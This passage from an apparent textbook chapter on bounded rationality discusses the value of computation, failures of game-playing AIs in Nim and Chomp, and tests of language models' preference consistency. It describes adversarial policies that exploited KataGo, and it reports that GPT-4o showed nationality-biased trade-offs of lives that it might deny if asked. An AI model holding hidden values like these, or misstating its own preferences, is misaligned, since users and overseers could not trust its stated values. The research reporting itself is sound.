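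The result doesn't move any problem in the table to an easier class. Written-out processes were already in P, and the building with forty keys would still need a linear program with trillions of variables. The result doesn't help with the blocks either, because a linear program allows fractions and would balance the towers by splitting a block. Kalai also lists a new polynomial algorithm for zero-sum games with chance moves and perfect information, but it doesn't make chess on a large board tractable, because the positions are not written out.

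A better worst-case guarantee for an algorithm does not necessarily make an agent faster. The simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in the 1940s, takes exponential time on some specially constructed problems, but Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025) reports that it has always run fast in practice.

### Deciding when to stop thinking

If finding the best action takes too much computation, we need another account of choosing well. Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of artificial intelligence, proposed in the 1950s that people satisfice. They set an aspiration level, examine options one after another and take the first that reaches it. They raise the level if good options are easy to find and lower it if they find none. A satisficing builder might accept the first split with a difference of at most 1 cm.

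Simon later distinguished substantive rationality, whether an action suits the agent's goals in its circumstances, from procedural rationality, whether the agent deliberated appropriately. Regret measures substantive rationality. The builder who ended with towers of 17 and 13 chose badly by that measure, but may have used a sensible procedure if there were a hundred blocks and one minute to place them.

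Satisficing leaves open how high the aspiration level should be. The statistician I. J. Good suggested an answer with what he called type II rationality: maximize expected utility after deducting the cost of the thinking. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this into a rule for programs around 1990. Treat each piece of computation c as an action with a value of its own:

VOC(c) = E[ value of the action chosen after c − value of the action chosen without c ] − cost of c.

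Both values are estimates in the light of what c reveals. The agent computes while some available computation has a positive value, then acts.

Suppose a builder with forty blocks has found a split with a difference of 4 cm, and loses a point for each centimetre of difference and each further minute of searching. From experience, the builder expects another minute to reduce the difference to 2 cm with probability 0.5, to 0 with probability 0.1, and otherwise to find nothing better. The expected gain is 0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.4 points. Subtracting the point lost by searching gives a value of computation of 0.4, so the builder should go on. Suppose the builder then finds a split with a difference of 2 cm. If the next minute has a 0.2 chance of finding a perfect split, its expected gain is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and its value is −0.6, so the builder should stop, even if a perfect split exists.

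In some settings the same formula yields an aspiration level. For example, the options might have values spread evenly between 0 and 100, with 2 points deducted for each inspection. When the best option so far is worth z, one more inspection brings an expected gain of (100 − z)²/200 before the deduction. At z = 80 this gain equals the deduction, so the agent should take the first option worth at least 80, which requires five inspections on average. Satisficing is the optimal policy here once the deductions are counted. An agent that inspected a hundred options would lose 200 points to gain fewer than 100.

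The formula has two weaknesses. First, it evaluates each computation separately, but changing the agent's choice may take two computations together. If neither could change the choice alone, the formula gives each a negative value, and the agent stops computing too soon. Second, estimating the value of a computation is itself a computation. An agent that first calculated whether the estimate was worth making would face the same question about that calculation, and so on without end.

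### Choosing a program instead of an action

Russell avoided the regress by changing what the standard applies to. In *Rationality and Intelligence* (1997), he distinguished several kinds of rationality. A perfectly rational agent does the best thing at every moment, given its information, as if thinking took no time. A calculatively rational agent would eventually find the choice that was best when it started thinking. The program that checks every split of a hundred blocks is calculatively rational, but it would take 20 trillion years to finish. Engineers therefore use shortcuts, and calculative rationality gives no guidance on which ones to choose.

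Bounded optimality, which Russell developed with Devika Subramanian, applies to the whole program. Given a machine M, a class of environments E and a utility function U, the bounded-optimal program is

l* = the program l, among all those that M can run, with the highest expected U when M runs l in E.

The time that M takes is part of what happens in E, so slow thinking automatically lowers the score. The program only has to score higher than the other programs would, so it doesn't have to calculate the value of its own computations.

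One of Russell and Subramanian's examples is a machine that sorts letters. Suppose a letter arrives every second and the designer has three programs for reading postcodes. The first takes 0.2 seconds and is right 90% of the time, the second takes 0.8 seconds and is right 97%, and the third takes 2 seconds and is right 99.5%. If a late answer is useless and these are the only programs the machine can run, the 0.8-second program is bounded-optimal. It missorts three letters in every hundred, and each is a mistake by the standard of perfect rationality.

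A program would lose exact bounded optimality if it wasted even a few instructions, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a looser version. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it does at least as well on all sufficiently hard cases as the best program does on the original machine. This lets researchers prove results about programs without perfecting every instruction. For example, an agent that doesn't know its deadline can run a method built for 1 second, then one built for 2 seconds, then 4, then 8, keeping the latest answer. If the deadline falls just before the 8-second run ends, nearly 15 seconds have passed and the last completed run took 4. The elapsed time is always less than four times the length of the last completed run, so a machine four times as fast makes up for not knowing the deadline.

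### When good choices look irrational

A program suited to its limits may make choices that seem to follow no consistent goal. The economist Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, asks which utility functions an agent can maximize in polynomial time when it makes many choices at once. Each of n choices contributes one component to a list x₁, …, xₙ, and utility depends on the whole list. The first theorem concerns symmetric functions, where swapping two components makes no difference, as for an investor who doesn't care which asset the income comes from. Maximizing expected utility is then NP-hard unless the function is a sum with a separate term for each choice:

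u(x) = u₁(x₁) + … + uₙ(xₙ).

If utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each choice, the agent can make each choice as if it were the only one, which economists call narrow choice bracketing. Forty two-way choices then need only eighty evaluations. Other utility functions can be much harder to maximize, as the two-tower problem shows. Let xᵢ be the height of block i if it goes on the left and minus that height if it goes on the right. The builder's utility is −|x₁ + … + xₙ|, which is symmetric but isn't a sum of separate terms, and a fast way of maximizing it would solve every two-tower problem. An investor who cares only about total income has a separable utility function only if they are indifferent to risk, so a cautious one can't in general maximize expected utility in polynomial time unless P = NP.

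Camara finds that some interaction between choices is manageable even when the utility function is not symmetric. For example, a person's needs for sunscreen and for a winter coat both depend on where they live. They can work out the best purchases for each possible location and then compare the locations. Camara calls utility functions that limit such interactions in the right way Hadwiger separable, and gives an algorithm that maximizes them efficiently. The proof that other functions are intractable assumed a version of the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that certain logic puzzles take time exponential in their number of variables. The hypothesis has since been proved false, as Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports. The algorithm still works, and the theorem about symmetric functions still holds because it assumes only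 P ≠ NP, but the exact boundary between tractable and intractable functions without symmetry now needs a different proof.

Camara's last theorem is the most relevant to judging agents. For many objectives, no agent can do all three of the following: choose in polynomial time, guarantee a share of the best possible payoff, and satisfy the axioms of expected utility. The proof assumes that some NP problems can't be solved in polynomial time, even by a program that gets some advice for each input size. Efficient algorithms can guarantee, say, half of the best payoff for such objectives, but they break the axioms, for instance by choosing at random.

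The block-stacking method from the start of this section shows how that can happen. A builder using it on the five blocks makes towers of 17 and 13, although two towers of 15 were possible. If offered only those two finished pairs, the builder would pick 15 and 15. An observer who took both choices as signs of preference would conclude that the builder has no consistent goal. The method is still a good one, since Ronald Graham proved in 1969 that its taller tower is never more than 7/6 of the lowest height possible. A builder with a separable utility function would look more consistent, because it would choose a side for each block based on that block alone. But if its rule sent every block taller than 5 cm to the left, these five would make towers of 21 and 9, and a set of blocks all taller than 5 cm would end up in one tower.

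These hardness results assume that the agent may face any menu of options, so they may not apply to an agent that faces only easy menus. Polynomial time is also a loose limit, and we can infer little from it about what an agent can compute in a second.

### Whether bounded optimality excuses every error

If a good program can pick the worse of two options, and do so inconsistently, a defender of the theory can explain any mistake by supposing that avoiding it would have taken too much computation. No bad choice could then refute the theory, a fault that Newell accepted in his principle of rationality.

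Bounded optimality is a more robust standard because it compares the agent with the best program for the same machine. In the corridor, working out the values takes ten short calculations. A model such as GPT-OSS-20B performs billions of operations for each token, so limits on computation don't excuse it if it moves right. The same applies to the mazes in which Arghal and colleagues tested that model. The largest had 225 cells, and a search that spreads out from the goal needs to visit each cell only once. In full mazes, a third of the model's actions were suboptimal. A program that combined the same model with a few lines of search code would run on the same hardware in almost the same time, do better in mazes and no worse elsewhere. The model alone is therefore not bounded-optimal for any set of tasks in which such mazes are common.

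The defender can still change the terms of the comparison. If the only permitted programs are those that a certain training run could have produced, the search code no longer counts, and if only one program is permitted, it is automatically the best. The defender can also choose environments that suit the program, since almost any habit is useful in some environment. The reply therefore succeeds only if someone chooses the machine, the environments and the permitted programs for reasons unrelated to the error. Even then, one bad choice proves little, because even the best program for reading postcodes missorts some letters. The comparison has to cover the whole range of tasks.

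Finding one better program is enough to show that an agent is not bounded-optimal, just as finding one shorter route would have shown that Helsgaun's was not the shortest. Showing that an agent is bounded-optimal is much harder because the proof must cover every rival program. Russell and Subramanian could give such proofs only for simple agents like the letter sorter.

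## How game programs miss winning moves in fully visible positions

An agent that can't examine every possibility has to choose which ones to examine, and it can miss the best action by using its computing time on the wrong ones. This can happen even in problems small enough to solve completely. Some board games are good for studying it because both players see the whole position and an exact calculation gives the right move. AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself from the rules alone, and beat the strongest programs of the time. Programs of the same design now play Go far better than any human but still overlook winning moves.

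### How an AlphaZero-style program chooses a move

An AlphaZero-style program has two neural networks, which usually share most of their layers. The policy network assigns a probability to each legal move in a position, to show which moves are worth examining. The value network estimates the game's result from that position, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win).

The program looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a new position. The value network scores that position, and the program adds the score to the average for every move on the way there, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves. At each step down the tree, the search takes the move a with the highest value of

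Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)).

Q(a) is the average score of the simulations that have gone through move a, and P(a) is the probability that the policy network gives a. n(a) is the number of times the search has taken a from this position, and N is the total number of visits to all the moves there. The second term, weighted by c, is a bonus for moves that have a high probability from the policy network but that the search has rarely tried. When the simulations run out, the program plays the most-visited move.

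The search can neglect a winning move if the policy network gives it a very low probability. Suppose that c is 1 and that untried moves start with Q = 0. The policy network gives the winning move a probability of 0.0001 and nearly all the rest to a mediocre move, whose average score stays at 0.2. After 10,000 simulations, the winning move's bonus is 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01, far below 0.2. The bonus reaches 0.2 only when √N is 2,000, so the search runs about four million simulations before it first tries the winning move.

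Training can make this neglect permanent. The policy network learns to predict each move's share of the search's visits in games the program plays against itself, and the value network learns to predict who won. A good search gives the networks better examples, and better networks improve the search. But if the search overlooks a good move, the visit counts train the policy network to keep giving that move a low probability. Designers add random noise to the policy network's move probabilities during training to make this less likely.

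### Nim and the nim-sum

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, tested this design on Nim, which has had a complete mathematical solution since 1901. Players take turns removing any number of counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To find the winning moves, write the heap sizes in binary and count the ones in each column. The nim-sum has a 1 in every column where that count is odd and a 0 where it is even. For the position [1, 3, 5, 5, 9], the calculation is:

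| Heap | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Nim-sum | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The nim-sum is 8 + 2 + 1 = 11. A player wins by leaving a nim-sum of 0 after every move. The opponent's next move changes exactly one heap, which makes at least one column odd, and the player can always make every column even again. Since the empty board has a nim-sum of 0, this player takes the last counter.

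A winning move here must flip the digits in the 8s, 2s and 1s columns of a single heap. Flipping them in 9 (1001) gives 2 (0010), so the player should take 7 counters from that heap. Flipping them in any other heap would make it larger, which the rules don't allow, so this is the only winning move. If the player takes 8 instead, this leaves [1, 3, 5, 5, 1]. The opponent can then remove the heap of 3, leaving two matching pairs, and win by copying each of the player's moves in the matching heap.

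### A winning move that four million simulations missed

Zhou and Riis trained an agent on the game that starts from [1, 3, 5, 7, 9], then tested it on [1, 3, 5, 5, 9]. The policy network gave a 97.4% probability to taking 8 from the last heap, although the value network scored that move −0.99. The search tried the winning move once in the first 64 simulations and did not try it again within the first 65,536. After about 4.2 million simulations, it had tried the move about nine times.

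Only 2 × 4 × 6 × 6 × 10 = 2,880 positions can occur from this point on, so there were more than 1,400 simulations for each. A program that worked backwards from the empty board, marking each of these positions as won or lost, would have found the winning move with certainty.

Zhou and Riis blame the policy network's extreme confidence in the wrong move, but the value network's estimate of the position after the winning move seems to have been wrong too. The four moves with the highest probabilities all had scores between −0.74 and −0.99. If the first visit to the winning move had returned a good score, its Q would have been well above theirs, and the search would probably have come back to it soon. The winning move's low probability then kept the search from visiting it often enough to correct the value network's error.

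Search can recover when the policy network gives a losing move a less extreme probability. In the six-heap position [1, 3, 3, 5, 4, 10], the only winning move is to take the whole heap of 10. The four moves the policy network ranked highest all lose, and the value network wrongly scored one of them 0.62, but the top-ranked move had a probability of only 47.4%. The search had visited the winning move three times after 1,024 simulations, but that move received 53.7% of all visits after 65,536 simulations and 99.1% after 4.2 million.

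### What happened on larger boards

Zhou and Riis trained separate agents for games with five, six and seven heaps, each starting with heaps of 1, 3, 5 and so on. They used the nim-sum to check how accurately the value network identified the winning player, on every position with five heaps and on 10,000 random positions with six or seven. The last column of the table gives the share of all positions in which the player to move can win, which is also the accuracy of always predicting a win for that player.

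| Heaps | Positions | Simulations per move | Accuracy of the value network | Accuracy of calling every position won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | about 90% | 90.0% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | just over 60% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | near 50% | 93.6% |

Even for five heaps, the crude rule does as well as the network, which makes the network's result less impressive. The network must have learned more than that rule, because it correctly evaluated the position after the best opening move as lost for the opponent. But an accuracy of 90% doesn't show that it can generally identify lost positions, which are the ones a winning player has to leave for the opponent.

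At the start of the seven-heap game, the policy network spread its probabilities almost evenly over the 49 legal moves, and the value network scored the resulting positions near zero. The three winning openings are taking 3 from the heap of 9, 7 from the heap of 11, or 11 from the heap of 13. Zhou and Riis mistakenly list the first as taking 7. After 4.2 million simulations, the two winning moves they list correctly had received 1.15% and 0.65% of the visits, less than the 2% each move would get if visits were divided equally.

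Zhou and Riis attribute the failure to parity, whether a count is odd or even. If you cover one heap in Nim, the others generally give little or no clue to who is winning, whereas a chess player who sees most of the board can usually make a reasonable guess. A neural network learns by gradually improving an approximation, and learning part of the nim-sum rule barely improves its predictions. Self-play also produces false training labels. If a player blunders in a won position and loses the game, the value network is trained to rate that position as lost.

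Two control experiments support part of this explanation. In the first, the researchers replaced the networks with tables that stored a separate entry for each five-heap position. The top-ranked move was then right about 80% of the time, roughly twice as often as with the policy network, so the self-play method can learn much of the game when it doesn't have to generalise from one position to another. In the second experiment, each player could take counters only from their own heaps. The best strategy under this rule is to take one counter at a time, and the policy network learned it within ten rounds of training. This shows that the network could read the board, but it is weak evidence about parity because the strategy is so simple.

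The networks were also very small. They shared a single layer of 128 units that processed the board one symbol at a time, and adding layers made training unstable. AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move in training, compared with 50 to 100 here. The researchers didn't test other kinds of network and say they did not set out to prove that the design can't master Nim. Queen Mary University of London's *NIM* describes a follow-up by Riis in which a network given only the current board stayed near chance, while one also given the previous board could learn the rule. The previous board makes it easier to compute who is winning, even though the current board already determines the answer.

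Larger networks can have similar blind spots. Zhou and Riis gave Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, a chess position with a forced checkmate in five moves. It did not find the mate after examining more than a million positions, although conventional chess engines typically find such mates almost instantly. Its policy network had given the right first move a probability of 16.5%, so the search probably examined that move and went wrong later in the sequence.

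### Champions and experts

A program can win from the normal starting position without knowing the best move in every position. Zhou and Riis call a player a champion if it gets the best possible result against any opponent from the start of the game. They call it an expert if it finds an optimal move in every position that legal play can reach. A champion may succeed by steering the game into positions it knows.

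Suppose a Nim game starts with one heap of 2 counters and a hundred heaps of 1. The first player wins by taking the whole heap of 2, because that leaves an even number of single counters and every later move takes exactly one. A program that has memorized this opening is a champion. To be an expert, it must also tell odd numbers from even ones, because with a heap of 2 and 57 single counters, the winning move is to take only one counter from the heap of 2.

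Programs without neural networks can also miss correct moves. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) gives an example from Awari, a board game in which players move seeds between pits. A database of perfect play showed that two top programs, Marvin and Softwari, chose a correct move in only 82% and 87% of cases, although experts had assumed they were almost perfect.

### Connect Four and Chomp

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) compared AlphaZero-style programs with perfect players in two games, Connect Four and Chomp. In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. In Chomp, a player picks a square on a rectangular board and removes it and every square below it, to its right, or both. Whoever takes the poisoned top-left square loses.

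One version of each program learned only from self-play. A second version also learned from the perfect player's best moves for some positions, through an extra training term that penalized the policy network for giving those moves low probabilities. The researchers recorded 60 full games for each version. They also tested the programs on positions reached by random moves, which is closer to a test of expert play.

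| Game | Training | Games without a mistake | Correct moves in full games | Correct moves in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Self-play only | 0 of 60 | 78.5% | 33 of 56 |
| Connect Four | With perfect player | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 43 of 56 |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | Self-play only | 0 of 60 | 60.9% | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | With perfect player | 34 of 60 | 94.8% | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | Self-play only | 0 of 60 | 47.4% | 14 of 35 |
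| Chomp, 10 × 11 | With perfect player | 60 of 60 | 100% | 29 of 35 |

The first player can always win at Chomp, but the self-play program made a losing first move in every game on both rectangular boards. It played correctly in the recorded games on square boards, where the winning strategy is simple. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves two arms of equal length, and then copies the opponent's moves on the other arm.

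With supervision from the perfect player, the program made no mistakes in full games on the 10 × 11 board, but it still chose wrongly in six of the 35 random positions. It had apparently learned to win from the starting position without mastering the rest of the game. In Connect Four, supervision delayed the first mistake by about four moves on average but never produced a perfect game. Some of the Connect Four mistakes may be harmless, because the solver scores wins by their speed, so a slower win could count as an error. The random tests are small, and the researchers trained each version only three times. Kong and colleagues' abstract for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML overstates these results by describing perfect play in Chomp and near-perfect play in Connect Four.

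The study also shows that self-play can train a program to misjudge positions. In Connect Four, the program won from 117 of the 814 positions that were lost according to the solver, because its opponent, the same program, failed to exploit the advantage. The value network would learn from such games that those positions were good. In Chomp, giving the program several recent boards, as Riis had done in Nim, didn't help. A move in Chomp can remove a whole region of the board, so the change from one board to the next doesn't reveal a simple rule.

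Supervision of this kind helps researchers find the cause of a failure, but it isn't a general fix, because supplying the best moves requires a program that already finds them.

### How a weak player beat KataGo

Computing perfect play in full-sized Go is infeasible, so even a superhuman program must have weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that some of these weaknesses are mistakes human amateurs would avoid. They attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, by training an adversary against a fixed copy of it. The adversary could make only legal moves, but it could run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

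The researchers' early adversary beat KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too soon, and a simple rule against early passing stopped this attack. They then trained another adversary with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move, enough for superhuman play. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

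The adversary led KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from game records and used it without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. The adversary was not a strong Go player in general and lost to amateurs.

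Superhuman play therefore doesn't guarantee competent play in every position. A win rate is an average over the positions that arise against a program's usual opponents, so a rare mistake hardly affects it. But an opponent who knows of a weakness can steer the game towards it every time. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before them.

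### The defences and later developments

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its training games from positions with the dangerous rings. By May 2023, this training had stopped the original adversary from winning any of 50 games, even when KataGo searched only 32 positions per move. But after the adversary trained further, it won 47% of games against a version that searched 4,096 positions per move.

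*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested the continued version of this defence and two others. A new adversary beat KataGo's May 2024 network in 56% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. The researchers then trained KataGo and an adversary against each other's latest versions for nine rounds. With some search, the final KataGo reliably beat the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary still won 42% of games against it at the same search level. Another adversary, trained separately with less than 5% of the computation used for the defended program, won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions but only 4% when it searched 4,096.

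Their remaining defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can directly relate distant points. The new program still had the weakness, losing 78% of its games to a newly adapted adversary while searching 65,536 positions per move. Training against known attacks had taught KataGo to resist them, but it remained vulnerable to variations that looked only slightly different to human players. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a much larger collection of attacks might work, but finding the attacks took about 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

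KataGo remains far ahead of humans in ordinary play. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 in a match where he received a two-stone handicap (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). Before the match, Shin called beating AI in an even game "currently impossible" (International Business Times, *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*). In the deciding game he focused on territory and avoided complicated fights. This is a normal way to use a handicap and doesn't suggest a trick like the adversary's.

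KataGo's developers released stronger transformer networks that summer. *Transformers are here*, from the Go analysis company AI Sensei, reports that the new networks misread fewer positions in complicated fights. This improves ordinary analysis, but only games against newly trained adversaries could show whether the weakness to ring-shaped groups is gone.

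## Whether the agent has consistent goals to choose by

The rules of Nim and Go supply the goal, so a move that turns a winning position into a losing one is a mistake. Outside games, an observer has to establish the agent's goal before calling any of its choices bad. An agent's assigned goal is the one in its instructions, its stated goal is the one it gives when someone asks what it wants, and its revealed goal is the one its choices would serve. These three goals can differ. In the mazes of Arghal and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B's assigned goal was to reach a square, but it sometimes collected a key that opened nothing.

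A goal can serve as a standard only if it is consistent. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, and has to pick one of the three. Whichever it picks, it prefers one of the others. So no choice is optimal, and regret is undefined because there is no best option to compare the choice with.

### Transitivity and revealed preference

An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever it likes A at least as much as B and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C. If there are finitely many options, a utility function can describe the agent's preferences if and only if they are complete and transitive.

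Economists look for such consistency in purchases. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts, Paul Samuelson introduced the first version of the test in 1938. An agent that buys one bundle of goods when it could have afforded another reveals that it likes the first at least as much. These comparisons can form chains: if x is revealed preferred to y and y to z, then x is revealed preferred to z. The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, adds one requirement:

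if x is revealed preferred to y, then x did not cost less than y when the agent bought y.

Suppose an agent buys apples and pears on two days. On Monday an apple costs 1 and a pear costs 2, and the agent buys one apple and two pears. On Tuesday an apple costs 2 and a pear costs 1, and it buys two apples and one pear.

| Day | Prices | Cost of (1, 2) | Cost of (2, 1) | Bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
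| Monday | (1, 2) | 5 | 4 | (1, 2) |
| Tuesday | (2, 1) | 4 | 5 | (2, 1) |

On Monday the agent could have bought (2, 1) and spent the remaining 1 on a third apple. If more fruit is always better, its purchase of (1, 2) shows that it strictly prefers (1, 2) to (2, 1). On Tuesday it could have bought (1, 2) and a third pear, so its purchase of (2, 1) shows the opposite preference. The two purchases violate GARP, and no fixed ranking of the bundles makes both purchases optimal.

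Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function makes every purchase optimal (Andrews 2026, *Revealed Rationality*). He also devised a score for how badly a set of purchases fails GARP, called the critical cost efficiency index. For a given fraction e, the index ignores any rejected bundle that cost more than e times what the agent spent. The score is the highest e below which no violation appears, so purchases that satisfy GARP score 1. In the fruit example, each rejected bundle cost 4/5 of what the agent spent, so the score is 0.8.

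### Budget choices by an early language model

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave this test to GPT-3.5-Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT. In each set of decisions, the model divided 100 points between two goods at 25 randomly generated pairs of prices, and the researchers scored the set as a whole. They ran 100 sets for each of four pairs of goods and gave the same tasks to 347 people in the United States.

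The researchers then changed how they presented the choice. They had originally stated each price as the number of units that one point would buy. In one new version, they stated it as the number of points that one unit cost, which left the affordable bundles unchanged. In another, the model picked from a list of 11 affordable bundles.

| Goods | People, original wording | GPT-3.5, original wording | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, options listed |
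|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money now or in a month | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for itself or another | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

In simulations, 99.9% of agents that chose at random violated GARP, so the test was demanding enough to catch careless choices. In the original wording, GPT-3.5 was more consistent than people. The new presentations made both less consistent, but GPT-3.5's consistency fell more. With the reworded prices, GPT-3.5 tended to allocate more to the more expensive good when dividing money between itself and another person.

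Chen and colleagues suggest that in unfamiliar formats the model fell back on phrases common in its training text, such as "50-50 split". But an agent that always spends half its points on each good would pass the test, because its choices maximize the product of the two quantities, which is a consistent goal. The violations must therefore come from habits that changed with the prices, or from misreading the prices.

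### Rankings of states of the world

Researchers have since asked whether models have consistent preferences over much more than goods. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders. They then fitted a utility model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x):

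P(model picks x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The fit improved with the size of the model. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

Some of these values were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it may deny this preference if asked directly.

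Combining the two orders hides one kind of inconsistency, because a model that always picks the first option would appear indifferent between all options. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) reports that models' choices between items depend on which comes first, on alphabetical order and on the wording of the question.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether the preferences extend to slightly different outcomes. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and turned each into a ladder of seven versions, from least to most desirable. Each model chose between every version and each of 30 fixed outcomes from outside the ladder, 20 times per pair. For each fixed outcome, a ladder gives a sequence of seven results, one per version. A coherent model should never choose a version less often than the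 one below it on the ladder. The table gives the percentage of each model's 3,000 sequences that met this condition.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |

The models could identify the better version. When GPT-5.4 with reasoning directly compared two versions from the same ladder, it chose the better one 99.4% of the time. Larger models did not reliably do better, since GPT-5.4 Mini outperformed the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. Reasoning helped every model in the table except GLM-4.5. Similarly, Andrews reports that *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found widespread violations of the axioms of expected utility, but substantially better compliance in models that used more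 reasoning.

The ladder test is strict because a single reversal spoils a sequence. A sequence of seven results has six steps, so if reversals were independent, a reversal rate of only 8% per step would lower the share of perfect sequences to about 60%, close to the average over all the models tested. The test is also lenient, because a model that gives the same answer for every version passes. Opus 4.6's choices changed little along the ladders, which may partly explain its high score, and Opus 4.6 also wrote the ladders. The results are compatible with the rarity of cycles in the earlier study, because that study compared randomly chosen outcomes, which usually differ much more than neighbouring versions on a ladder.

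Some inconsistency remains even when the wording and order are fixed. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven models with downloadable weights to compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. When GPT-OSS-20B had to choose whom a runaway car should hit, it usually chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Random noise around a single ranking can't produce such a cycle.

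A model that mixes several rankings can choose in a cycle even if each ranking is consistent. Suppose it answers a third of the time from the ranking A, B, C, a third from B, C, A, and a third from C, A, B. It then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, in each pair two times in three. Chawla and colleagues found that such mixtures often predicted models' choices better than a single ranking did. They suggest that a model contains several perspectives, each with its own values. But predicting some models' answers about city populations also required several rankings, even though only one ranking is correct, so the mixture may partly reflect different ways of guessing.

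The most recent of these tests had similar results. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gave five models 12 sets of moral vignettes, which varied in severity and order of presentation. A single ranking of moral principles fitted 36 of the 60 sets of choices. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, with a single ranking fitting 10 of its 12 sets.

### Stated preferences and conduct

Even if an agent ranks outcomes consistently on a questionnaire, that ranking may not guide its behaviour. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) defines a model's stated preferences as the principles it gives in reply to general questions, and its revealed preferences as the pattern of its decisions in concrete scenarios. The line between the two is unclear. Mazeika and colleagues count their forced choices as stated preferences, since the prompt explicitly asks which outcome the model prefers. When they asked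 open questions instead, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60% of the time.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) showed in *Mind the Gap* that the measured gap between a model's stated values and its choices depends greatly on the answers it is allowed to give. They ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for each of 24 models, first from abstract comparisons between the values and then from the model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, the correlation between its two rankings was about 0.2 (1 would mean identical rankings). The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons. When models could also give these answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them,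 because few clear choices remained. A low correlation may therefore come from forcing a model to choose where it has no settled preference.

Strategic games add another difficulty because a player may give up something now for a later gain. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this by using only the last round of each game, when no later gain is possible. Preferences fitted to the models' answers to questions still mispredicted their play, most consistently how much money they took for themselves.

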